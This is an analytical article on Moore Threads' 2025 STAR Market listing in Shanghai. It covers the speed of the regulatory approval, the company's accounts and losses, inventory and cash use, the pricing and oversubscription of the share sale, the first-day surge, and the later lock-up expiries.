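# Moore Threads' December 2025 listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and the rush into Chinese GPU shares

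## The company and the speed of its approval

On 5 December 2025 Moore Threads, a Beijing company that designs graphics processors, began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. It had not yet made a profit, but it had raised 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion), and its shares closed that day 425% above the offer price. The exchange and the national securities regulator had cleared the listing in 122 days, which the Chinese financial press called a fast-track approval.

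A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed the first ones to draw images on a screen, but the same structure suits the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks, and GPUs are now the usual chips for training and running AI models. Moore Threads (摩尔线程) sells what it calls full-function GPUs. CITIC Securities (中信证券), the investment bank that sponsored the listing, explains the term in its recommendation letter, *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025). Some GPUs only render graphics, others only compute, and a full-function chip does both. The bank's examples of full-function GPU makers are Nvidia and Moore Threads, a comparison that favors the company whose shares it was selling.

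Moore Threads designs chips and pays outside foundries to make them. By the time it listed, it had released four generations of chip architecture for desktop computers, cloud services and AI data centres. The AI business is young. According to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025), the company launched a cluster of 1,000 GPU cards in December 2023 and one of 10,000 cards by the end of 2024, and AI clusters brought in 184 million yuan in 2024, over 42% of its sales.

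According to the company's listing announcement (摩尔线程, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书*, 2025), the founder, Zhang Jianzhong, held posts at the Chinese businesses of Hewlett-Packard and Dell before working at Nvidia from April 2006 to September 2020, as a global vice-president and general manager for Greater China. Moore Threads was legally established on 11 June 2020, while he was still at Nvidia, and started operating in October, which is why histories of the company give different founding months. Zhang became general manager and chairman only at the end of 2023. He controlled 36.36% of the shares before the offering and 30.94% after it, directly and through four partnerships.

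In October 2023 the United States put Moore Threads on its Entity List of organisations to which exports of American technology need a licence. The company says the restrictions limit its purchases of American materials and its access to intellectual property and design tools that contain American technology, and add some cost in changing suppliers. Caixin goes further, reporting that Moore Threads lost access to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., on which it had relied for its high-performance chips, and that this slowed its research.

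### Two stages of approval

China used the STAR Market, which opened in 2019, to test its registration system for new listings. A company applies to the exchange, which sends it written questions, publishes the answers and submits the application to a listing committee. If the committee approves, the application goes to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) for final consent, known as registration. Once registered, the company has twelve months to sell its shares.

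The exchange deliberately conducts its questioning in public. In 上交所 (2019), a set of answers to journalists from the board's first months, it said that first letters averaged more than 40 questions, many of which drew out matters, such as old share transfers, that reviewers had previously kept in their own files. The sponsoring bank and the other advisers have to check the answers and describe how they checked them.

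Approval means only that the company met the conditions for listing and answered the questions it was asked. Every such prospectus, including MetaX's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), warns near the front that no decision by the exchange or the CSRC guarantees the truth of the company's disclosures or amounts to a judgment on its profitability or the value of its shares.

"Fast-tracked" should therefore mean only that the company went from acceptance to registration quickly compared with other applicants. Whether the exchange held it to a lower standard, by waiving a threshold or skipping a step, is a separate question, because a regulator can speed up an application simply by reviewing it before others.

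### How fast it was

| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Exchange accepts the application | 0 |
| 17 July | Exchange sends its first letter of questions | 17 |
| 26 September | Listing committee approves | 88 |
| 30 October | CSRC grants registration | 122 |
| 5 December | Trading begins | 158 |

*估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), a newspaper feature from the week of the share sale, reported that Moore Threads had gone from acceptance of its application to approval faster than any other company the STAR Market's committee had approved in 2025. MetaX, a Shanghai GPU designer, is the closest comparison because the exchange accepted both applications on the same day. MetaX reached the committee and listed later than Moore Threads.

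Enflame (燧原科技), another Shanghai designer of AI chips, went through the process in 2026. The exchange's first letter to it is dated 11 February, according to 燧原科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), the reply that the company filed on 16 April. The committee draft of its prospectus, Enflame (2026), followed on 8 June, 117 days after the first letter. Moore Threads had needed 71 days from first letter to approval. Enflame and its advisers spent 64 of the 117 days writing their answers, so the exchange does not account for the whole gap.

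The public dates also leave out the preparation. The company's lawyers, Jingtian & Gongcheng (竞天公诚律师事务所), state in *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行人民币普通股股票并在科创板上市的法律意见书* (2025) that they started work in September 2024 and had put in more than 3,500 hours. Moore Threads became a joint-stock company in October 2024. Its board approved the listing plan on 15 May 2025, its shareholders approved it on 25 May, and CITIC's internal committee cleared the application on 29 May. So the application was nearly ready before the government announced the reform usually credited for it.

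### The reform and the listing standard

When the lawyers began, an unprofitable company like Moore Threads had little prospect of listing in Shanghai. Regulators had become stricter with such applicants in 2022, after a run of scandals, and on 27 August 2023 the CSRC announced that it would slow the pace of new listings. Caixin's *China to Reopen STAR Market to Loss-Making Tech Firms* (2025) reports that this in practice closed the STAR Market to unprofitable companies. *Restarting IPOs for Unprofitable Companies* (Quan, 2025) dates the last such listing before the pause to 14 September 2023. By March 2025, a meeting chaired by the head of the CSRC had produced a promise to support "quality" technology companies that were not yet profitable, which raised hopes that the ban would end. Moore Threads' board voted about two months later.

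Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, reopened the STAR Market to unprofitable companies on 18 June 2025, in a speech at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. The "1" in his "1+6" package is the growth tier, a segment of the market for companies not yet profitable, whose stock symbols carry a "U". China Daily's *STAR Market reforms good for tech gains* reported that a newly listed company can leave the tier after two profitable years with combined profits above 50 million yuan, or by passing a one-year test. The tier is a label and adds no listing requirements, according to an exchange official quoted in Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025), which counts 32 existing companies moved into it. That matches Quan's tally of 54 companies that had listed without profits since January 2020, minus the 22 that had since become profitable.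 Moore Threads entered the tier on its first day of trading, and ordinary investors had to sign a risk statement before buying a growth-tier stock for the first time.

Two of the six accompanying measures bear on this case. One is a trial of confidential pre-review, in which the exchange questions a company before its application becomes public, so that the company does not have to disclose its technology and plans too early. The memory-chip maker CXMT used pre-review. It replied to a second round of questions on 19 November, but the reply was published only on 30 December (长鑫科技, 2025). Pre-review can make the public timetable very short because much of the questioning is already over. It does not appear to explain Moore Threads' 88 days, since the exchange issued its pre-review guidelines on 13 July, two weeks after accepting the company's application, and sent its first letter four days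 after that.

The other concerns the fifth listing standard. The STAR Market has several alternative sets of thresholds, and a company needs to meet only one. The fifth is for unprofitable companies with promising technology and an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan. The exchange had not applied it since 2023, but Wu put it back into use along with the growth tier, and the measure allowed for extending it to new sectors, including artificial intelligence. Moore Threads instead applied under the second standard, which also has no profit test, and the listing announcement sets out the company's figures against each part of that standard.

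| Second standard | Threshold | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected market value | At least 1.5 billion yuan | About 53.7 billion yuan at the offer price |
| Revenue in the latest year | At least 200 million yuan | 438 million yuan in 2024 |
| Research spending as a share of revenue, over three years | At least 15% | 626% (3.81 billion yuan) |

Moore Threads cleared all three thresholds, two of them by a factor of more than thirty. Its low revenue, only 609 million yuan over the three years, made the research ratio easy to meet. Revenue was the hardest threshold. Subtracting the 2022 and 2024 figures from the three-year total leaves about 124 million yuan for 2023, well short of the 200 million required. The company would therefore have failed the second standard a year earlier, even if regulators had been eager to approve it.

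The reform therefore helped Moore Threads by making the regulator willing to approve loss-making companies again. The second listing standard had stayed in the rulebook throughout, but the pause had covered more than the fifth standard. Centec Communications, the last unprofitable company to list before the pause, had used either the second or the fourth.

In late December 2025 the exchange extended the fifth standard to makers of commercial rockets, and at the next Lujiazui Forum, in June 2026, Wu announced that it would also cover companies building large AI models, as China Daily's *Greater support for emerging tech* (2026) reported. Moore Threads had not needed this standard because it had chip sales.

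### The exchange's questions

The exchange questioned Moore Threads in two rounds before the committee met. In the first, by letter of 17 July, it asked whether customers were reordering, a weak point for a young chip company. gmt8press' *Response from Moore Threads and intermediary agencies to the first round* (2025) summarises the reply. Buyers of the graphics products reordered at a fairly high rate. For the AI products, the company could say only that repeat buying was at a growth stage and that cluster customers were willing to test the next generation. It offered its expected orders as a better guide to future results. The AI projects under negotiation were all large clusters using its Pinghu series cards. The company reported purchase intentions, some deliveries in the first half of 2025, and product tests that were either finished or partly assessed.

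The exchange had reason to press Moore Threads on whether intentions to buy would become sales. The company's five largest customers had accounted for more than 80% of revenue in every period it reported, so losing one or two orders could change a year's results.

Enflame's file shows in more detail what the exchange wants to know from a loss-making chip designer. The letter has 14 headings, including core technology, prospects for profit, related-party dealings, suppliers, inventory, receivables and the use of the money raised. Under the first heading, the exchange asked whether Enflame's chips were so closely fitted to Tencent, its main internet customer, that the company would struggle to win others. It also asked Enflame to justify a large write-down on second-generation products, give its market share in numbers and analyse how far it was behind the foreign leaders.

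The lawyers' opinion on Moore Threads shows how detailed the checks were. The lawyers reported two tax fines of 50 yuan each, 18 leases not registered with the housing authorities, and two changes to the company's articles, in 2022 and 2023, made without the shareholder vote that the articles required. They also disclosed that 0.54% of the shares were frozen because of an arbitration between two investors. They considered none of this a serious obstacle to listing.

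### Favour or efficiency

The 88 days were read in two ways from the start. In *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*, a China National Radio report carried on the exchange's website, Niu cited market observers who saw the approval as a sign of better and more efficient review, and who noted that it came on the hundredth day after the "1+6" announcement. Caixin's report on the same decision emphasized the speedy approval of a company with deep losses and American sanctions against it. That emphasis invites a less comfortable reading, in which the state rushed through a company it wanted funded.

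The evidence for political priority is good, and most of it is official. In May 2025, before Moore Threads applied, several ministries and the central bank issued a guideline promising priority in public offerings to companies that achieve breakthroughs in critical core technologies. Moore Threads presented itself in those terms. In the letter to investors that opens the final prospectus, 摩尔线程's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), Zhang commits the company to solving GPU problems in fields that matter to national strategy. Even the admirers in Niu's report praised the speed for serving the nation's priorities. Being on the Entity List probably helped, because it marked Moore Threads as the kind of company the policy was for.

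Evidence that the exchange lowered its standard is much harder to find. Moore Threads met thresholds that were already in the rulebook, went through written questioning, and had spent most of a year preparing its file. MetaX, also a Chinese GPU designer, reached the committee later, which suggests that being one was not enough to secure the fastest possible approval. The dates are consistent with officials preferring Moore Threads, but also with the company answering faster and having less to explain.

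The dates also can't establish that the review was thorough, since a quick review can be careful or careless. The efficiency reading is overstated on this point. Most likely, Moore Threads got priority under a policy the government had already announced, for an application that met the ordinary rules.

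## What the accounts showed: revenue, losses and the promise of profit

The exchange could approve Moore Threads' listing without requiring a profit, but investors still had to judge whether the company's losses would end. Moore Threads' *已审财务报表* (2025), the accounts that Ernst & Young Hua Ming audited for the listing, showed its past results.

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
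|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46 | 124 | 438 | 702 |
| Gross margin | −70% | 26% | 71% | 69% |
| Research spending | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 557 |
| Net loss | 1,894 | 1,703 | 1,618 | 271 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,467 | 1,720 | 1,633 | 317 |
| Cash used in operations | 1,490 | 1,158 | 1,955 | 1,164 |

In 2022 Moore Threads sold its products for well below their direct cost. In 2024 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, was 71%, which is high for a hardware company.

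The adjusted loss leaves out one-off items such as subsidies and investment gains. In 2022 the largest of these was a charge of 455 million yuan for staff shares that vested immediately. Without that charge, the loss grew in 2023, so the steady fall in the net loss makes the early progress look smoother than it was.

Some press reports give different losses, taken from earlier drafts of the filing. The final accounts label the annual figures "restated" and correct an earlier error. The correction added 19 million yuan to both accumulated losses and capital reserve at the start of 2022, leaving total equity unchanged. The figures probably differ because of a higher charge for staff shares, which would have this effect because the company settles it in shares rather than cash.

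### Why the company lost money

The losses came from research, which cost about six times revenue from 2022 to 2024. Moore Threads records all of it as an expense in the year it spends the money, so a new chip adds to losses long before it earns anything. According to 摩尔线程's *2025年年度报告* (2026), by the end of 2025 the company had spent 994 million yuan on Pinghu, the chip behind its S5000 AI card, and 772 million on Quyuan, the previous generation. Pay for its 1,009 researchers, 79% of the workforce, made up more than half of research spending in 2025.

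Moore Threads' research costs hardly change with sales. They fell slightly in 2025, to 1.31 billion yuan, while revenue more than tripled. The company could therefore become profitable by selling far more without spending much more on research, provided it kept most of its margin.

### A few large orders

The growth came from AI computing, mainly from clusters, which the company sells as whole installations of cards, servers and networking equipment. Clusters brought in 555 million of the 702 million yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025. Although Moore Threads designs full-function GPUs, data-centre products made up 97% of its sales for all of 2025. Desktop graphics cards, workstation cards, edge modules and laptops together brought in 26 million yuan, under 2%.

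Clusters are large purchases that few buyers make, so the company relies on its top five customers. At the end of June 2025, one of its customers, identified only as Customer R, owed 81% of the money customers had yet to pay.

By then, signed contracts still to be delivered had shrunk to 66 million yuan, from 327 million at the end of 2024. Revenue fell accordingly, from 413 million yuan in the second quarter to 83 million in the third, when sales barely covered their direct costs. The company lost 453 million yuan that quarter, far more than in the whole first half. In the fourth quarter, revenue jumped to 721 million yuan, nearly half the year's total. Because revenue varies so much between quarters, a single quarter's growth rate means very little.

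### Paying suppliers in advance

Moore Threads has to pay in advance to get its chips made. Its prepayments rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.13 billion in June 2025, and one supplier held 71% of that sum. The company attributes the rise to larger purchases, industry practice and changes in its "internal and external environment".

A supplier may be unable to deliver goods that Moore Threads has already paid for. This has happened once, when the United States put the company on its Entity List and foreign suppliers could no longer ship its orders. Moore Threads made full provision for about 45 million yuan of prepayments it did not expect to recover. A similar failure at its main supplier in 2025 would have put 803 million yuan at risk.

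Purchases from related parties (businesses with ties to the company or its insiders) rose from 1% of all purchases in 2022 to 36% in 2024, then fell to 28% in the first half of 2025. Such deals can hide prices that favour one side. CITIC, the listing's sponsor, concluded that none was clearly unfair or seriously compromised the company's independence. The listing announcement describes them mainly as a supply risk, because production would suffer if these suppliers failed to deliver and Moore Threads couldn't find substitutes. It doesn't estimate the extra cost of switching suppliers.

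### The forecast and the promise

Moore Threads expected to make a profit in 2027 at the earliest, and described this as a forward-looking estimate, not a commitment. The company has no controlling shareholder, since nobody directly owns 30% of it, but the filings call its founder, Zhang Jianzhong, its "actual controller". He and the four partnerships through which he holds votes agreed to extend their lock-up, the period in which they may not sell, by 12 months if the company has no profitable full year by the end of 2027. They would extend it by another 12 months if there is still none by the end of 2028, and by 12 more if there is none by the end of 2029.

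A separate trigger applies if adjusted profit in 2025, 2026 or 2027 is more than 50% worse than in 2024. The adjusted loss shrank by a third in 2025, so the trigger did not apply that year.

The promise is fairly mild. Zhang would have to wait longer to sell but would lose no shares, and outside investors would get no compensation. The second trigger is based on adjusted profit, but the wording does not specify which measure decides whether the company is "profitable", a distinction that began to matter in 2026.

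### Profit arrives early

Moore Threads ended 2025 with revenue of 1.51 billion yuan and a net loss of 1.00 billion yuan, or 1.09 billion on an adjusted basis. Share-based pay accounted for about 353 million yuan of the net loss. TrendForce's *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025* reported that in the first quarter of 2026 the company made its first quarterly net profit since listing.

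| Quarter | Revenue, million yuan | Net profit or loss, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 289 | −112 |
| Q2 2025 | 413 | −158 |
| Q3 2025 | 83 | −453 |
| Q4 2025 | 721 | −277 |
| Q1 2026 | 738 | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | 998 | −41 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,552 | 49 |

Third-quarter revenue grew very fast, rising 55% from the previous quarter. This is a better guide than the 1,774% year-on-year growth reported in headlines in October 2026, because revenue a year earlier was only 83 million yuan.

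For January to September 2026, the company reported revenue of 3.29 billion yuan and a net profit of 37.7 million. 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026) compared this with the 2027 forecast and described it as profitability for the period. The adjusted result was still a loss of 131 million yuan. 卜 pointed out in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that operating costs exceeded revenue by about 80 million yuan, and that the company needed other income and investment gains to make a profit. Some of those gains probably came from the listing, since Moore Threads had been putting spare cash into financial products.

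The third quarter was stronger. Moore Threads made its first adjusted profit, 20 million yuan, or about 1% of revenue, after spending 571 million yuan on research, 88% more than a year earlier.

Whether Moore Threads makes a profit in 2026 depends on the last quarter. The company lost 277 million yuan in the same quarter of 2025, and a loss of more than 38 million this time would wipe out its net profit for the year so far. If it avoids that, it will have reached an annual net profit a year earlier than it forecast. An adjusted profit for the year looks much harder, because the company would need to earn more than 131 million yuan on that measure in three months.

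The gross margin is the main reason for caution. It fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the second, and the nine-month figures imply about 50% in the third. Tencent Technology's *摩尔线程绕不开“解禁潮”* (2026) attributed the fall to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the delivery of clusters. Clusters have lower margins because they contain equipment that Moore Threads buys from others. In the first half of 2025 their margin was 66%, against 85% for cards sold alone. But clusters already made up 79% of sales then, and the overall margin was 69%, so the shift towards them can explain only part of the fall. Higher memory costs, lower prices or both probably account for the rest.

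### How a profitable company runs down its cash

Moore Threads' operations used 3.31 billion yuan of cash in the nine months for which it reported a profit. A company can report a profit while using cash because accountants record sales and costs at different times from the payments.

If the company pays for chips in advance, its cash falls but its profit doesn't change, because it now holds a claim on its supplier. When the chips arrive, that claim becomes inventory, again with no effect on profit. The company records the revenue and the cost of the chips only when a customer takes delivery, and the customer may not pay until months later. A company that orders more each quarter than it sells can therefore report profits while its bank balance falls.

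Yicai's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026) puts inventory at 3.36 billion yuan at the end of September, up 2.03 billion since December. Prepayments were 2.60 billion, up about 0.8 billion, and unpaid customer bills were 994 million, up nearly 0.6 billion. Together these increases come to about 3.4 billion yuan, close to the whole cash outflow.

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when operations used 2.96 billion yuan of cash, almost three times the net loss. The company attributed this to larger purchases for expanded production. Over the 21 months to September 2026, operations used 6.3 billion yuan, compared with the 8 billion raised in the listing. Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan of cash left, enough for about 15 months at the 2026 rate, not counting its other financial investments or any new borrowing.

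### Stock for growth, or unsold risk

Yicai reported in a headline that inventory was larger than nine months of revenue. That comparison understates how large the inventory was relative to sales, because accountants value inventory at cost and revenue includes profit. The inventory would last about 13 months at the third-quarter rate of deliveries, measured at cost.

Moore Threads has attributed its purchases to expansion and strategic stocking. That is plausible, since it must pay early for scarce parts and the memory it buys is getting more expensive. It also has a very large potential customer in JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, which has agreed to work with it on a planned cluster of 100,000 cards. Cambricon, a Chinese rival, has also built up inventory worth more than its nine-month revenue, so the pattern is not unique to Moore Threads.

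The company's history also supports this reading. In June 2025 it had 1.13 billion yuan in prepayments and only 66 million yuan in undelivered contracts, which looked alarming, but it sold 2.54 billion yuan of products over the next twelve months. Finished goods also made up only 9% of its inventory in June 2025. Most of the rest was materials and half-made products, as one would expect from a company preparing to build more.

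The stock looks more worrying given how quickly these chips age. CITIC's recommendation letter puts the life cycle of a data-centre GPU at 12 to 24 months and says demand comes in "pulses", with buyers pausing to use up what they have. Thirteen months of stock is a lot in such a market, especially as Moore Threads is already developing Huashan, an AI chip on its next architecture. An unnamed private equity investor told Tencent Technology that chip designers plan capacity on assumed orders for the next year or two. Chinese cards cost about 100,000 yuan each in 2026, the investor said, and if memory costs pushed that to 200,000 or 300,000 without better performance, big technology companies would not be able to afford them. Orders from regional computing centres might then have to make up the shortfall.

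The sales record makes it more likely that the company built up most of its inventory to support growth. But writing off even a tenth of the inventory would cost about 336 million yuan, nearly nine times the net profit the company reported for the nine months.

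## The offer price, the oversubscription and the first-day surge

Moore Threads sold 70 million new shares, 14.89% of the company after the offering, at 114.28 yuan each. Existing shareholders sold no shares in the offering. The sale raised 8.0 billion yuan, or 7.58 billion after costs, and valued the company at 53.7 billion. Most of the costs were fees of 392 million yuan to the sponsoring and underwriting banks.

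### How the price came about

Before a STAR Market sale, fund managers and other institutions bid for shares on behalf of the accounts they run. Wallstreetcn's *4.82 million investors rushed to buy Moore Threads, who got the shares?* (2025) reported bids from 286 institutions, covering 7,787 accounts, at prices from 88.79 to 159.57 yuan a share. According to the company's results announcement, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市发行结果公告* (摩尔线程, 2025), Moore Threads and CITIC Securities then agreed on a price after considering the bids, the valuations of similar companies, the company's funding needs and the risk of failing to sell the shares.

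These bids are a poor guide to what the institutions thought the company was worth. Every successful bidder pays the same price, whatever it bid. A bid below that price wins nothing, and the underwriter throws out the highest bids, so a fund does best by bidding close to where it expects the others to bid. 7,555 accounts, or 97% of those that had bid, applied at 114.28 yuan, so nearly all the bidders had offered at least that much.

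The offer price of 114.28 yuan probably came from the funding plan. According to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？*, Moore Threads wanted 8 billion yuan, with 7 billion for three chip projects and 1 billion for working capital. Selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan raises 7.9996 billion, while a price of 114.29 yuan would have raised slightly more than 8 billion. The company and its bank seem to have divided the target by the number of shares and checked that the bids would support the result. If so, they set the price to meet the company's needs, and investors might well have paid more.

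### Expensive next to whom?

Moore Threads had no profits, so the listing announcement uses the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by annual revenue, instead of the usual comparison of price with profits. At the offer price, the ratio was 122.5 on 2024 revenue. The announcement compares this ratio with those of six other chip companies.

| Company | Price-to-sales ratio, 19 November 2025 |
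|---|---|
| Cambricon | 478 |
| Jingjia Micro | 82 |
| Hygon | 54 |
| Nvidia | 35 |
| AMD | 14 |
| Qualcomm | 5 |
| Average | 111 |

Moore Threads' 122.5 was slightly above the six-company average of 111, but most of that average comes from Cambricon, whose shares had soared that year. The other five average 38, so Moore Threads was selling at more than three times their level.

The comparison is also unfair to Moore Threads because it uses 2024 revenue, which was badly out of date by November 2025. The company expected revenue of 1.22 to 1.50 billion yuan for 2025, which lowers its price-to-sales ratio to between 36 and 44. That is close to Nvidia's ratio, although Nvidia was highly profitable and Moore Threads was still losing money on every measure.

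In the last funding round before the listing, at the end of 2024, private investors bought shares at about 74.64 yuan, which valued the company at 30 billion yuan. The offer price was 53% higher. Wallstreetcn put the rise in valuation at 80%, but part of that increase is the new money raised in the listing.

### Who could apply, and for how much

The company set aside 14 million shares for strategic investors, who agreed in advance to buy at whatever price was set. It initially allocated 80% of the other 56 million to institutions and 20% to retail applicants. Retail demand then triggered the clawback, a rule that moves shares from institutions to the public when retail applications exceed 100 times the shares on offer.

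| Group | Shares before clawback | Shares after clawback | Shares applied for | Oversubscription after clawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 14.0 million | 14.0 million | 14.0 million | None |
| Institutions | 44.8 million | 39.2 million | 70.4 billion | 1,796 times |
| Retail applicants | 11.2 million | 16.8 million | 46.2 billion | 2,751 times |

Oversubscription is the number of shares applied for divided by the number on offer. The headline figure of 4,126 times is the retail ratio before the clawback. That figure is correct, but the lower retail ratio after the clawback, also correct, matches the odds that applicants faced.

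The odds of winning were 0.036% for each lot of 500 shares. Most accounts applied for many lots, about 19 on average, so their chance of winning at least one was higher than that headline figure. With 33,600 lots for 4.83 million accounts, roughly one account in 144 could win.

### Demand without cash

Retail investors applied on 24 November without paying, and only the winners had to pay, by 26 November. Winners failed to pay for 29,302 shares. Only the strategic investors paid before the application date, in full by 19 November. Applying without paying was already well established. 福建安井食品's *首次公开发行股票发行公告* (2017), the offer document for a frozen-food company's Shanghai listing, states that neither retail nor institutional investors needed to pay when they applied.

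At the offer price, retail investors applied for 5.3 trillion yuan of shares and institutions for another 8.0 trillion. Together they applied for about 248 times as many shares as the company had in total. The retail investors who were allotted shares paid 1.9 billion yuan. Applicants didn't need to have the money or set it aside, so the applications can't show how much investors had available to put into Chinese chips.

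Retail investors had to already hold other Shanghai-listed shares, and the value of those holdings limited how much they could apply for. Applying for more within that limit improved their odds at no cost. Wallstreetcn noted that STAR Market debuts in 2025 had risen by more than 200% on average and that no new mainland share had lost money for its buyers that year. Even an investor who knew nothing about GPUs therefore had good reason to apply for as many shares as possible. The expected profit on an average application was about 1,700 yuan, based on the first-day close.

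A very high oversubscription ratio is therefore weak evidence about any one company. MetaX, which sold its shares in early December, had a retail success rate of 0.033%, according to Huanqiu's *沐曦股份上市在即，能否复刻摩尔线程“肉签”神话？* (2025). Moore Threads' rate was almost the same.

The institutions' lock-ups are better evidence of conviction, because they required a sacrifice. Each institution chose one of three tiers, and the strictest barred it from selling 70% of its shares for nine months. About 94% of the institutional shares went to accounts in that tier, presumably because it earned them a larger allotment. These investors gave up the chance to sell most of their shares in the early excitement, though they had good reason to think the offer price was low.

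### The first day

Only 29.4 million shares could be traded on 5 December, of which retail applicants held 16.8 million and institutions held 12.6 million that were not locked up. This free float was 6.25% of the company, worth 3.4 billion yuan at the offer price. Millions of people had just failed to get shares, so the tens of thousands who had them could demand high prices.

Moore Threads opened 468% above its offer price on its first trading day, Caixin reported, and closed at 600.50 yuan, a gain of 425%. STAR Market shares normally can't move more than 20% in a day, but the exchange lifts that limit for a new share's first five trading days. Under the normal limit, Moore Threads would have needed ten trading days to reach its first-day close.

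That close valued the company at 282 billion yuan, counting all 470 million shares. Holders of 94% of those shares could not sell, and the tradable shares that set the price were worth 17.6 billion yuan.

A winning lot cost 57,140 yuan and was worth 300,250 at the close, a gain of about 243,000. Anyone who sold at the day's high made more than 280,000, which Huanqiu called a record since China extended the registration system to all its mainland boards. CITIC had to buy the shares that winners failed to pay for, and by the close it had gained 14 million yuan on them.

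At the close of the first day, Moore Threads' 70 million new shares were worth 34 billion yuan more than buyers had paid for them. The company received none of this gain, which was over four times what it had raised and which economists call "money left on the table". On paper, institutions had gained 19.1 billion yuan, retail investors who were allotted shares 8.2 billion and strategic investors 6.8 billion.

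The 34 billion yuan overstates what buyers could make, since they could sell fewer than half of these shares that day. A fairer estimate values the institutional shares locked up for nine months at their price on 7 September 2026, when the lock-up ended, and most of the strategic shares at the last close before their release in December. That gives about 24 billion yuan, still three times the amount raised.

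### Three explanations for the surge

The offer price may have been too low. Nearly all the bidders had offered at least 114.28 yuan, and a funding target seems to have determined the price. CITIC, the sponsor, also had mixed incentives. A higher price would have raised its fee, but the STAR Market requires sponsors to invest in the sale, and a CITIC subsidiary bought 1.4 million shares. The subsidiary's paper gain on the first day was 681 million yuan, compared with 392 million in fees for all the banks, but it has to hold the shares for two years, so that gain was far from certain.

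Underpricing is common on the STAR Market but can't account for the whole rise. A 200% gain, roughly the 2025 average, would have taken the shares to about 343 yuan. The close was also nearly four times the highest institutional bid, made no more than three weeks earlier. Even strategic bidding can hardly explain such a wide gap.

Nothing in Moore Threads' business suggests that investors had new reasons to value it more highly. Its listing announcement states that no event with a large effect on the company had taken place since it published its offer document. Investors could point to Cambricon as a comparison, but Cambricon's price-to-sales ratio would have put Moore Threads at about 446 yuan a share, well below the 600.50 yuan at which it was trading. That price valued the company at 644 times its 2024 revenue.

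Scarcity explains the rest better. Investors disagree about what a young company is worth, and when very few shares are for sale, the most optimistic buyers can buy them all and set the price. Pessimists can push the price down only by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The exchange allowed short selling of Moore Threads from the first day, but there were few shares to borrow because the float was so small.

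A price inflated by scarcity should have fallen as more shares became available, whereas one based on a correct forecast of the company's growth should have held up as the company grew.

### What happened to the price

| Date | Share price, yuan | Gain on offer price | Company value, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025, close | 600.50 | 425% | 282 |
| 11 December 2025, peak | 941.08 | 723% | 442 |
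| 12 December 2025 | About 815 | 613% | 383 |
| 7 September 2026, close | 415.48 | 264% | 195 |
| 4 December 2026, close | 272.57 | 139% | 128 |

The shares peaked on their fifth trading day, the last one without a price limit, and were 13% lower a day later. The listing announcement had warned investors about the small float and the lack of price limits, and told them not to follow the crowd blindly into new shares.

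On 7 September 2026 the nine-month lock-up ended and institutions could sell another 25.8 million shares. These made up only 5.5% of the company but nearly doubled the free float. The shares fell 20%, the exchange's daily limit, to their lowest close since listing, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026). The institutions were still up 264%, so they had large gains to lock in by selling.

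Investors had known the date since the listing. In a market where pessimists could easily sell short, the price would have adjusted beforehand. Some of the long decline from 941 to about 519 yuan may have been that adjustment, but a further 20% fall on the day suggests that it was incomplete.

By 4 December the shares had lost another third, leaving them 71% below their peak and 55% below their first-day close. They fell even though revenue had more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026 and the company was close to breaking even, sooner than it had forecast. Its market value had dropped to 32 times its revenue over the latest four quarters.

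This pattern fits the scarcity explanation best, though other things changed too. Three other Chinese GPU designers, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, had listed after Moore Threads, so investors had more companies to choose from. In August 2026 Moore Threads announced plans to list in Hong Kong, which could add more shares. The fall in its gross margin probably hurt the share price too.

The share price a year later also gives a rough estimate of the underpricing. About a third of the first-day gain remained, and some of that reflected the company's progress during the year. The offer price was therefore probably too low, but by much less than the first-day gain implied.

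### The December release

The twelve-month lock-up ends on Saturday 5 December 2026, so the shares can be traded from Monday 7 December. 东方财富网's *摩尔线程：1.86亿股限售股将于12月7日上市流通* (2026) puts the number of shares at 185,906,357, or 39.55% of the company. Pre-listing investors hold 173 million of them, and nine of the strategic investors hold the other 12.6 million. Caixin reported that the release would raise the free float from 11.73% of the company to 51.29%.

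第一财经's *下周902.34亿元市值限售股解禁，摩尔线程-U解禁506.72亿元居首* (2026) valued these shares at 50.7 billion yuan, over half the value of all shares due for release on mainland China's exchanges that week. This works out at 272.57 yuan a share, the price 张 (2026) also reported in *利好！超500亿元限售股解禁前夕，千亿国产GPU龙头，重要公告*. At that price, 40% of Moore Threads was worth almost as much as the whole company had been at the offer price.

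Holders may sell fewer shares than the number due for release, and several state-owned holders have said they will keep theirs. But many early investors paid far less than 114.28 yuan and would make a large profit by selling, even after the past year's fall.

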